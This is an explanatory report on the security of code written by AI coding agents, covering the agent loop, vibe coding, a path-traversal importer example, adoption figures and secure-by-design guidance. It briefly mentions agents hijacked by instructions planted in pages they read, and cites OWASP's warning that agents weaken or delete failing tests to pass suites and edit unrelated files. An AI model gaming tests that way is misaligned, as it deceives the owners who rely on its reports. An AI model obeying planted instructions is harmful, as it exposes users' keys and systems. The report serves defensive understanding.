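# Coding agents and the unsolved problem of secure-by-design code

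## How coding agents work and what makes code insecure

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task from a request in ordinary language. It reads the existing project, edits files, and runs commands and tests, repeating these steps until its language model treats the task as finished. These agents became common in 2025 and now write a large share of new code. Most of that code works, but much of it contains security flaws. The person who requested the software rarely mentions security beforehand or looks for flaws afterwards. The code is therefore far from secure by design, which would mean ruling out whole classes of flaws from the start. The way agents work does much to explain how these flaws arise.

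### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

The AI coding tools of 2021 to 2024 mostly completed what a programmer had started typing. GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot as a tool for "suggesting whole lines or entire functions". The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, and so had at least a chance to read it. The code editor chose which surrounding text to send to the model, and the model could not open other files or run the code it wrote.

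Access to tools changed this, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues explain in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). An agent can search the project for relevant code, write to files, run a compiler and tests, and use the error messages to try again. The paper traces the shift to late 2024, when reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) arrived and AI companies worked to make models call tools reliably. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as changing from driver to reviewer. The two kinds of tool now overlap, and Copilot itself has an agent mode.

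### The agent's loop

An agent has two main parts, a language model that only produces text and an ordinary program around it called the harness. The harness gives the model a list of available tools and checks its output for requests to use them. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

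Suppose the owner of a small web application asks an agent to build a document importer. Customers should be able to upload an archive (one file that bundles many others, such as a ZIP file) and find the documents in their own folder on the server. The harness sends this request to the model along with standing instructions, the tool list and the current working directory.

The agent usually starts by searching for the places where the application already handles uploads and reading those files to learn the project's conventions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this phase gathering context. The agent may then make a plan. Codex has a tool for keeping a task plan up to date, and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, has a mode in which it explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The owner could catch a bad design by reviewing the plan carefully, but can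 skip this step when in a hurry.

The agent then edits the code, a step closely tied to testing. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes an agent editing until the code compiles, using the compiler's errors as a guide, and then continuing until the tests pass. If the project has no tests, the agent may write them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example session for a request to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the two relevant files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports success in a short message.

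That message also ends the loop, because the harness stops when the model replies without a tool call. A developer can cap turns or spending and require approval for sensitive commands, but by default the model's own output determines when the job is done. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent "hands back something it believes works".

That belief rests mostly on commands that succeeded. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues in which three agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The explanation given there is that execution failures drive the agents' loop. The study covered test maintenance rather than security, but the same mechanism plausibly applies to both. A missing bracket stops the compiler and gets fixed within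 seconds, whereas a security flaw usually produces no error that would prompt the agent to fix it.

Long sessions add a smaller problem because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions can get lost this way and advises users to keep lasting rules in a project file. A security rule that the owner stated only at the beginning could be lost before the agent writes the code it applies to.

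### Vibe coding and the unread change

On a team, an agent's work normally arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to the code base that other developers review, revise and then merge. The reviewers are supposed to notice problems the tests missed.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which Fowler (2026) reproduces in *Vibe Coding*. Karpathy described a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it, pasted error messages back without comment, and let the code grow beyond what he could easily follow. He had weekend projects in mind. Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, wants to reserve the term for this practice. He uses "agentic programming" for developers who let models write all their code but still review it and care about its structure.

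The distinction is sound but may not hold up well in practice. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026), an engineer with 25 years of experience, admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for production software. He compares this to using another team's service at a large company without reading its source code. The comparison bothers him because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also sees that each time unread code works, it becomes easier to accept the next change unread. This is only one developer's account, but it suggests that unread code is not confined to hobby projects.

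### Vulnerabilities and how to test for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend to allow. Two catalogues help engineers talk about them, and the names are easy to mix up. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a numbered list of types of flaw, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives as examples CWE-89, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types ends up running as a database command, and CWE-787, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation.)

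The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register lists flaws in particular products. It holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains. Thousands of CVE records can share a single CWE number. An unreported flaw in a private tool has a CWE type but no CVE record.

Tests divide in a similar way. A functional test checks that a program does what the request called for, and a security test checks that it withstands a particular attack or misuse. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) runs both kinds on code from agents and keeps both hidden from the agent while it works. It counts a task as a success only if the code passes both, because a program that does nothing passes every security test.

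### The importer that works

Wu and colleagues mention the example of a document importer in passing. An archive stores a name with each document, and the name can include a location, such as a subfolder called "invoices". The simplest importer adds each name to the path of the customer's folder and writes the document there. This works correctly for any archive produced by an ordinary program.

But whoever makes the archive chooses the name, which can include steps up to the parent folder. Someone who prepares an archive by hand can give an entry a name that leads out of the customer's folder and into another part of the server. The importer follows the name literally, so it may overwrite another customer's document or a file that the application runs. This type of flaw is called path traversal (CWE-22).

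A reasonable set of tests for this importer might look like this:

| Test | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An archive with three documents: all three appear in the folder | Functional | Pass |
| An archive with subfolders: the importer recreates them | Functional | Pass |
| An empty archive: the customer sees a clear message | Functional | Pass |
| A damaged archive: the import stops with an error | Functional | Pass |
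| An archive with a name that leads outside the folder: nothing outside changes | Security | Fail |

More functional tests of the same sort would not reveal the flaw, because testers have no reason to include a malicious name in them. A year of use by honest customers would not reveal it either. The defence is a short check, unnoticeable to honest customers, that works out each document's full destination before writing it and refuses any destination outside the customer's folder.

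The agent left it out, and the request gives no hint of it. The owner asked for the documents to appear in the folder but never said that the importer must write nowhere else, which is the rule it broke. The owner most likely never thought of this rule, though anyone would agree to it at once if asked. Security rules that a request leaves out are unstated policies. They cover such things as who may act, which data the program must withhold and which places it may reach.

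Wu and colleagues followed a real agent through a similar job, in which the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a missing component that imports configuration files from an archive. The agent wrote its own test program, noticed that a corrupt archive would wrongly count as a successful import, and fixed that. It stopped once all 33 of its checks had passed, but none of them had tried hostile input. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. The agent had read the uploaded text with a parser whose default setting lets the text create arbitrary objects inside the program, a different flaw from path traversal. Two of the other five models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, chose the parser's restricted setting and passed every test, so the secure choice did not reduce functionality here.

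The security non-profit OWASP states in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a test suite provides no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. If the agent did not account for an attack when it wrote the code, it is unlikely to test for that attack.

Another case that Wu and colleagues describe is even closer to the importer. The task included a function that reads a file from an address supplied by a user, in an application that runs AI models. The correct version also checks that the file is inside the directory set aside for models. None of the six models wrote that check. GPT-5.6-Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests. The agent's own trial run could not have exposed the gap, because it had put its trial files inside the permitted directory. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any sign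 in the function of which files a server may read on a client's behalf. An agent has to think about who will call the function, and with what intent. Hand-picked cases cannot establish how often agents fail to do so, but they do show that an agent can work carefully and produce code that passes its tests, yet still leave a serious security hole.

### Insecure code and insecure agents

The importer's flaw is in the finished program and endangers the people who use it. Coding agents can also be attacked while they work. An agent reads bug reports, documentation and web pages, and an attacker who can write to any of these can plant instructions for it. Many developers also give their agents full access to their own accounts. OWASP devotes most of its guidance to the danger that an agent under an attacker's influence will leak passwords and keys, install malicious packages or tamper with the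 systems that build and release the software. The usual precautions are to confine the agent to a sealed environment, give it few permissions and short-lived credentials, and treat everything it reads as untrusted.

This report is about the security of the code that agents write, which overlaps with the security of the agents themselves. A hijacked agent can plant a vulnerability on purpose, and an agent that recommends a nonexistent software package gives attackers a name under which to publish a malicious one. But agents also write insecure code without being hijacked. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested had no network access, and security experts had checked their specifications for any wording that pushed toward the vulnerable design, yet the agents still wrote flaws in the course of ordinary work.

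## How much software agents now write

How far such flaws spread depends on how much software is written by agents, and nobody has counted that directly. Estimates come from surveys of developers about their own work, from a few companies that publish the share of their own code written by agents, and from researchers who search GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, for traces that agents leave. People often quote these figures side by side, although they measure different things.

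### What developers report

In one of the largest recent surveys, JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, questioned more than 15,000 professional developers around the world between May and July 2026. Of these, 68% said they used coding agents at work every day, and JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts weekly use at 90%. JetBrains (2026) had reported in April that 90% of developers regularly used some kind of AI tool at work in January, chatbots included. In about half a year, agents became roughly as common as AI tools of every kind had been before. Claude Code went from 18% of developers to 39%, and Codex from 3% to 16%.

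Someone who uses an agent every day may still write most of their code by hand, so JetBrains asked the same developers how their previous month's work code was divided. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, developers attributed about 47% of the code entirely to agents, about 38% to themselves with some AI help, and about 27% to themselves with none. These figures add up to 112% because developers picked ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled to a total of 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

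Even that figure is an average over developers, so someone who wrote 200 lines in the month counts as much as someone whose agents produced 50,000. If heavy users of agents also produce more code, which seems likely, the agents' share of all code is higher than that average.

The share of code written by agents also varies widely around the average. About 22% of developers have agents write more than 80% of their code, while a slightly larger group still writes around three quarters of its code by hand. Senior developers use agents for a larger share of their code than juniors do. Developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript report the highest agent shares, 54–55%, and those who work in C and C++ still write the most by hand. The high shares for JavaScript and TypeScript matter for security because these languages run much of the web, where programs constantly take input from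 strangers.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower numbers in its April 2026 survey. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work at least occasionally, up from 31% in 2025, and that 40% of developers used them daily. Growth between spring and summer may explain some of the gap between that 40% and JetBrains' 68%, but the two companies also surveyed different people. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

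JetBrains weights its answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products, which removes some of the distortion. But if developers who like agents are keener to answer questions about their tools, they will be over-represented in every region and language, and weighting can do little to correct that. The rise is too steep for this bias to explain, since both companies recorded large increases within a year, but the exact level is uncertain by many percentage points.

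### What companies count

The best-known company figure comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on 22 April that 75% of its new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that the share was 25% in 2024. Pichai's own text, *Cloud Next '26* (2026), does not define the measure, so it is unclear whether Google counts lines or characters, whether it includes suggestions that complete half a line, and how it treats passages that engineers later rewrite.

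The 75% figure also does not refer to agents. Pichai wrote that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which suggests that much of the 75% came from older tools that complete what an engineer is typing. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless cites the same announcement for the statement that 75% of Google's new code is "agent-generated".

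Other companies' figures look similar but measure different things. Snap reported that AI generates 65% of its new code. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* explains that Meta's 65% is a target for the share of its engineers who use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all Meta's engineers wrote equal amounts, the company could reach that target with AI involved in only about half of its code. For Anthropic, techyes' *Google says 75 percent of all its new code is ai generated* (2026), a weak source because it is an unsigned news item, gives 70 to 90% as of February. That is the share written "with Claude Code", which could also include code an engineer and the agent worked out together.

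Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, used an even looser measure. It asked 1,149 people who write code or manage developers how much of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and the average estimate was 42%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites this alongside Google's figure and concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. That seems right, because a handful of technology companies, several of which sell AI coding tools, do not represent banks, hospitals and government departments.

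In October, Pichai said that the share of AI-written code had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026). 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes employees joking among themselves that the AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder. Memes are poor evidence of code quality, but they are a reminder that an engineer can spend longer on AI-written code before approving it than writing it would have taken.

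### Traces on GitHub

GitHub activity provides evidence of agent use that does not depend on anyone's memory or definitions. Developers save their work there in commits, small batches of changes with a short description, and many agents sign the commits they help make. Agents also open pull requests from recognisable accounts, and developers keep instruction files for agents in their projects.

In April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for all of these marks in about 128,000 established projects and about 12,800 started since the end of August 2025 (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026). They estimated that 26–33% of the established projects and 72–76% of the new ones used agents. The upper figures allow for projects in which agents probably worked without leaving a mark. Agent use in established projects had grown quickly. Earlier rounds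 of the same research put it at 15–19% in October 2025 (Robbes and colleagues) and 22–29% by February (*Agentic Much?*).

A project can count as using agents because of a single instruction file, so the share of commits is a better measure of how much agents write. Among projects that used agents, the median share of commits carrying an agent's mark was close to 30% in new projects and about 10% in older ones. In some new projects, almost all commits carried one.

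The true share is probably higher, because developers can turn the signature off. Robbes and colleagues found that, among commits that appeared to be purely human, the median commit added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. They consider it implausible that people suddenly began writing three times as much per commit, and suspect that many of these commits came from agents.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. To be included, a project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars (roughly, "likes" from other users). A project only a few months old reaches 100 commits more easily with an agent's help, so the thresholds may have favoured projects that use agents. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents, whose makers are not typical developers. One individual created more projects with agent traces than Microsoft did during the period.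 The 72–76% figure therefore describes busy new open-source projects, not new software in general.

GitHub has access to more data than outside researchers do, and its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes a record year for activity on the site. More than 40% of the pull requests that developers opened in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*, 2026). About 110 million pull requests began this way in September, roughly six times as many as in March.

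These figures imply that about 90 million pull requests in March were not drafted by agents. If the agents' share in September was only just above 40%, that number had grown to around 165 million. Either people became much more productive in six months, perhaps with other kinds of AI help, or GitHub fails to recognise some of the agents' work.

Counting only publicly visible signs of an agent gives a much smaller figure. Amplifying (2026), a small company that tracks coding agents, examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on 1 December and found such signs in 17.8%. GitHub probably uses its own records of which tool opened a request, whereas Amplifying can count only what an agent displays or a developer leaves in place. The sample also covers only minutes of activity on GitHub.

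When code carries no agent signature, researchers can look for signs of AI in the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) used a classifier, a model trained to tell AI-written from human-written Python functions, on more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions from the United States, but that the gain in output was only 3.6%. This method catches code that a developer pasted from a chatbot, but it cannot separate that code from an agent's. The paper also appeared in January, before most of the growth that GitHub recorded.

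### How much of it reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the most detailed study of the subject, also found a mismatch between code and output. It followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. It paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

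The economists separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises while they work, and agents that work unattended and deliver a finished pull request. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents added, and 180% with all three. The effect shrank at each step from written code to published software:

| What a developer produces | Amount after adopting all three generations, relative to before |
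|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a bad measure of the value of coding agents' work, because an agent can produce thousands of them in minutes and a developer may delete or replace most before release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as review. Suppose AI multiplies the incoming code by a factor A while people put in the same effort as before. The output of the next stage then grows by the factor

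[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when incoming code rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for human effort. The observed pattern fits a σ of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute. At a stage where θ is 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Raising output beyond that requires more human effort or a tool that takes over the human part.

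In the model, AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it. That assumption fits a careful team but not vibe coding, where people publish code that nobody has read. A team that stopped reviewing code could release more than the model allows, but it would lose its chance to notice a flaw like the importer's.

Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, by a lot in some and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, but the data are not enough to determine which. The finding is mildly reassuring for security, because a vulnerable app with no users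 endangers few people. But the marketplaces do not cover companies' internal software, where a flaw can expose customers who have never heard of the program.

The estimates have other gaps. The figure for releases covers only developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI, so it misses people who published their first release because they had an agent. Demirer and colleagues also studied adoptions only up to December 2025, before the newest models. And developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. To check whether this affected the results, the economists applied the same method to two ordinary tools without AI and found very small effects. They also cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, so more activity on GitHub does not necessarily mean that a given task takes less time.

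### Why agents spread so quickly

Even if little of the extra code becomes software that people use, developers have adopted agents quickly, partly because agents became able to finish larger tasks. A tool that completes a line saves a few seconds, whereas an agent can fix a bug or build a feature while the developer does something else. Adoption has sometimes, though not always, jumped when the tools improved. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, the number of developers starting with Claude Code rose sharply around the release of Opus 4 in May 2025, and Codex gained users quickly when OpenAI gave it internet access in June. The weekly number of new Codex users then stayed roughly level through the release of GPT-5, a better model, in August.

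Models have also become much cheaper to run, and JetBrains suspects that some heavy users moved to Codex because it allowed more use for the money. Demirer and colleagues count as costs both the bill for the model and the time a developer spends writing requests, setting up the tool and checking the result. An agent that works alone for longer needs less supervision, but the developer still has to check its work, and that is the easiest part to skip for someone who already trusts the tool.

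Managers have also pushed for agents to write more code, as Meta's target shows. In the Stack Overflow survey, half of senior executives reported using agents daily, a larger share than among developers.

Finally, agents let people who cannot program make software. Services such as Replit and Lovable take a description in ordinary language and return a working application. By Amplifying's count, Replit's agent is one of three that together account for 94% of the agent output visible on public GitHub, although that count includes a commit for every request a Replit user makes. Most of the other figures leave these people out. JetBrains surveyed professionals, Demirer and colleagues excluded services aimed mainly at non-developers, and the GitHub samples of Robbes and colleagues required a long record of commits. A shop owner who publishes a booking page built by an agent would probably appear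 in none of these three studies. The owner also has no colleague to review the code and could not judge it by reading it.

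## What secure by design would require of an agent

People who cannot read code depend on their software being secure by design. Engineers broadly agree on how to build such software, but they worked out the idea for human programmers and their employers, so applying it to coding agents takes some interpretation.

### Where the idea comes from

The principles behind "secure by design" are much older than the phrase. In 1975, as shared computers were becoming common, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for keeping users away from information that was not theirs. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the two MIT computer scientists hoped at least to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

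Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults, a program should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. The rule makes mistakes easier to notice, because people who are wrongly refused complain and somebody fixes the program, whereas wrongly letting people in may go unnoticed for years.

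Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the powers the job requires, which limits the damage from an error. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line. Inspection is necessary because normal use rarely reveals an unwanted way in, as the document importer showed. The remaining rules are open design (security should not depend on keeping the design secret), separation of privilege (requiring two keys is safer than requiring one), least common mechanism (users should share as little machinery as possible) and psychological acceptability (protection should be easy to use correctly).

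In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), two other American agencies and partners from six other countries turned such ideas into advice for software companies. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) defines a secure-by-design product as one that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. A secure-by-default product is safe out of the box at no extra charge. CISA (2023) announced an updated edition that October.

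The word "reasonably" is open to argument, but the reasoning behind the advice is more precise. Companies had long sold software first and fixed it later, leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense. CISA and its partners observed that many vulnerabilities come from a few root causes, so a company can prevent many flaws by removing one cause.

To prevent SQL injection, for example, a programmer can check all the text visitors type for dangerous characters, but has to do so correctly everywhere the program uses the database. A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text cannot become part of the command. CISA recommends parameterised queries, along with web templates that automatically neutralise visitors' text before displaying it. Memory-safe languages similarly prevent errors in how a program uses memory. The agencies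 accept that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities.

### Official positions in 2026

CISA's campaign has since lost two of its chief architects, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, CyberScoop reported, although the agency's acting director said the work would remain a priority. According to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025), they left in April 2025, while companies were urging the agency to scale back its pressure on them. The initiative still had a programme manager that June. Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025) quotes the manager comparing secure design to locking the front door of a house.

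The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, and SAFECode, an industry group, have kept working on the same theme. In July, CIS (2026) announced a new version of their guide to assessing software security practices. The guide refers to CISA's work as ongoing and covers AI-written code directly. According to CIS's *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice*, companies should not assume that such code is secure and should review, test and validate it as they would code written by people. This is sensible advice for a company with reviewers, but it gives little guidance on how an agent should write the code.

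The US standards agency, NIST, maintains the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices that companies can fit into their usual way of working. It finished version 1.1 in February 2022 and released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. That draft was still the latest entry on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page in April 2026. NIST has also been writing a practical guide to applying the framework, and the latest comment period for *DevSecOps Practices* (2026) ended on 9 November.

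In the draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) recommend practices for any kind of software development, which would include work by agents. They do not expect readers to be security experts, but they warn that carrying out the practices requires security expertise. Most vibe coders lack it, so their agents would have to supply it. A separate NIST profile from July 2024 covers the development of AI models. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* makes suggestions for updating the framework itself, so NIST's guidance on AI-written code may well expand.

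In a speech on 24 March 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), demanded that companies design and train AI coding tools "from the outset" so that they do not introduce vulnerabilities. On the same day, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published a list of "commandments" for vibe coding. The first, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is that AI models must produce safe code out of the box. This applies the secure-by-default principle to the agent itself, since users should not have to ask for security. Chismon considers the risks of today's AI-generated code intolerable for many organisations.

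Horne nonetheless sees an opportunity, because people also write insecure software. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites NCSC research in which defects per line of code stayed roughly constant while the amount of source code in systems doubled every 42 months, which implies that the number of defects doubled at about the same rate. If agents speed up the growth of code without lowering the defect rate, the number of defects will rise even faster.

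Chismon also wants hosting platforms to place strict limits on what a program can do, whoever wrote it. A platform could then prevent the importer from writing to the rest of the server. But the importer needs access to every customer's folder, so the platform could not easily stop one customer from overwriting another's documents, and the application's own code has to do it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software-based products to follow secure-by-design principles, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes in connection with vibe coding. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main duties, including secure default settings, apply from 11 December 2027. These duties fall on the manufacturer whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The Act covers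 products that companies put on the market, so a tool that a business builds only for its own use would generally fall outside it.

The British government has taken a softer approach with a code of practice for organisations that develop or sell software. Users can respond to an evaluation survey until December 2026, according to Cyber Exchange's *New Code of Practice to Improve Software Security*. In *Generative AI in Software Development*, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large computer systems for borders and policing, expects heavy reliance on agents to create potentially severe security gaps unless people review the code stringently. Like CIS, it recommends review, which is of little use to people who have nobody to review their code.

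### Why working code may still be insecure

Functional tests and security requirements have different logical forms. A set of functional tests contains a limited number of inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each with a correct result, y₁ to yₙ. A program P passes if

P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

A security requirement covers every input that an attacker could choose:

for every such input x, running P on x causes no forbidden effect.

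The importer must not write a document outside the customer's folder for any possible archive, including those that no honest customer would make. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a negative kind of requirement and considered it hard to prove, because the developer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

Adding more tests helps little. Suppose that one archive in a million triggers a flaw and a tester tries 1,000 archives at random. The probability that none of them triggers it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000, or about 99.9%. Functional tests are even less likely to find the flaw, because they use the kinds of archives that honest customers would submit. An attacker needs only one archive that triggers the flaw and can build it deliberately.

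Security tests are much better at finding known attacks, but each one still checks only the inputs it contains. Confidence that the code handles other inputs safely has to come from its design. If every write in the importer goes through one short function that rejects destinations outside the folder, a reviewer can reason about that function without considering every possible archive. A machine-checked proof can make this reasoning rigorous.

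The same request also allows many different programs. Here are four ways to build the importer, all of which could pass the functional tests described earlier:

| Design | Effect of a name that leads outside the folder |
|---|---|
| Add the name to the folder's path and write there | The document lands outside the folder |
| First delete known ways of writing "parent folder" from the name | The importer stops only the variants its author thought of |
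| Work out the final destination and refuse any outside the folder | The importer refuses the document |
| Store the document under a name the server makes up, and keep the original only as a label | The name has no influence on the location |

The second design relies on a list of everything forbidden, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. If the list omits a variant, the importer lets it through and nobody notices. The third design permits only what belongs in the folder, so a mistake is more likely to block an honest customer, who will complain. The fourth removes the root cause because the attacker can no longer influence where the document goes.

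The owner's request does not distinguish between these designs, so whoever writes the code has to choose, and in vibe coding that is the agent. It may choose well, but the need to pass functional tests gives it no reason to prefer the third or fourth design to the first. Sonar analysed more than 4,400 pieces of AI-written code and found no correlation between passing tests of individual functions and security. Sonar sells code-checking tools and so has an interest in that result, but there is good reason to expect it, because insecure code can pass the same functional tests as secure code.

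### What an agent would have to do

The official advice mostly addresses companies and developers, but it implies a fairly clear set of tasks for an agent. The first is to work out who might attack the program and what needs protecting, which security engineers call threat modelling. CISA recommends a threat model tailored to each product, and Booth and colleagues recommend classifying every type of data the software will handle and taking particular care with sensitive data and logins. An agent could do this while it explores the project. For the importer, it would ask who can upload an archive, whose documents are on the server and which parts of the archive the uploader controls. Booth and colleagues count incorrect trust assumptions among the causes of vulnerabilities, and the importer makes one when it trusts the names inside an archive.

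The agent then has to turn the answers into rules, including rules the request left out. For example, only signed-in customers may import documents, and each may write only to their own folder. Complete mediation means that these rules apply wherever the program accesses a document. If the application later gains a second way to upload documents, such as a phone app, that route needs the same checks. In tests, agents often miss unstated policies like these.

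When writing code, the agent should prefer constructions that rule out a whole class of flaw, such as parameterised queries or the fourth importer. Booth and colleagues also suggest using input formats that are easy to validate, and standard security features instead of custom ones. A well-tested login system has already survived many attacks that an agent might not think of while writing its own. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made this kind of choice when they restricted the parser in the configuration importer described earlier.

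Safe defaults matter just as much once the program is running. New documents should be private, the database should not accept connections from the whole internet, and there should be no default administrator password. CISA says that customers should not have to deal with complex security settings, and that products should make it obvious when someone turns a protection off. An experienced administrator might correct a bad default before launch, but someone who built a booking page by describing it to an agent probably does not know the setting exists, so whatever the agent chose will likely stay in place.

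Most programs also depend on packages, components that other people publish for reuse. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these invented names. If an agent tries to install a nonexistent package, it gets an error and can correct itself. Once an attacker has published a malicious package under that name, the installation succeeds and the agent loses its clearest warning. The agent therefore has to check who maintains a package, how many people use it and how old it is. OWASP is suspicious of any package that is less than 30 days old or whose only maintainer has published nothing else.

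A genuine package can also be a bad choice. Models learn from old code, so they often suggest versions that were current during training but have since been found vulnerable. Agents can look up known vulnerabilities before installing anything. Booth and colleagues also recommend that developers check that each component is still maintained and regularly look for changes of ownership, since a new owner may be less careful or even hostile.

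All these protections have to survive later changes. Suppose a customer complains that the importer rejects an archive, and the owner asks the agent to fix it. The quickest fix may be to delete the check that rejected it. OWASP warns that agents sometimes make a test suite pass by removing or weakening failing tests, and that they often edit files unrelated to the request. Similarly, an agent asked to make the program faster might store a user's permission instead of checking it each time, a shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder were already sceptical of in 1975. If the owner later withdraws the permission, the program must delete the stored copy too. Booth and colleagues recommend recording security decisions and the reasons for them, which is particularly useful to an agent that starts its next session with no memory of why a check is there.

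Finally, the agent should disclose its assumptions. It might tell the owner that only signed-in customers can import documents, that it assumed staff should not be able to read them, and that the importer does not scan for viruses. An owner who cannot read the code can still tell whether these statements match what they want. But disclosure cannot replace the other tasks. If an agent wrote the first importer and added a warning about malicious archives, it would leave the owner with a problem they could not solve. CISA wants to end this shift of responsibility onto customers.

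This is a lot of work for a small program, and CISA acknowledges that secure design can raise development costs. Booth and colleagues advise companies to match their effort to the risk. A script that renames holiday photos on its author's laptop needs almost none of these precautions, whereas a page that stores patients' appointments needs most of them. The agent can judge the risk only after considering possible attackers, so threat modelling is worthwhile even for small requests.

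### Rules that nobody stated

If an agent does everything the owner asked but a rule is missing, it is sometimes fair to blame the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the full passenger list. The airline might want this restriction so that someone at the right level reviews any police request for the list. No programmer could infer such a rule from a request for a booking system, because it depends on how the airline wants to run its business.

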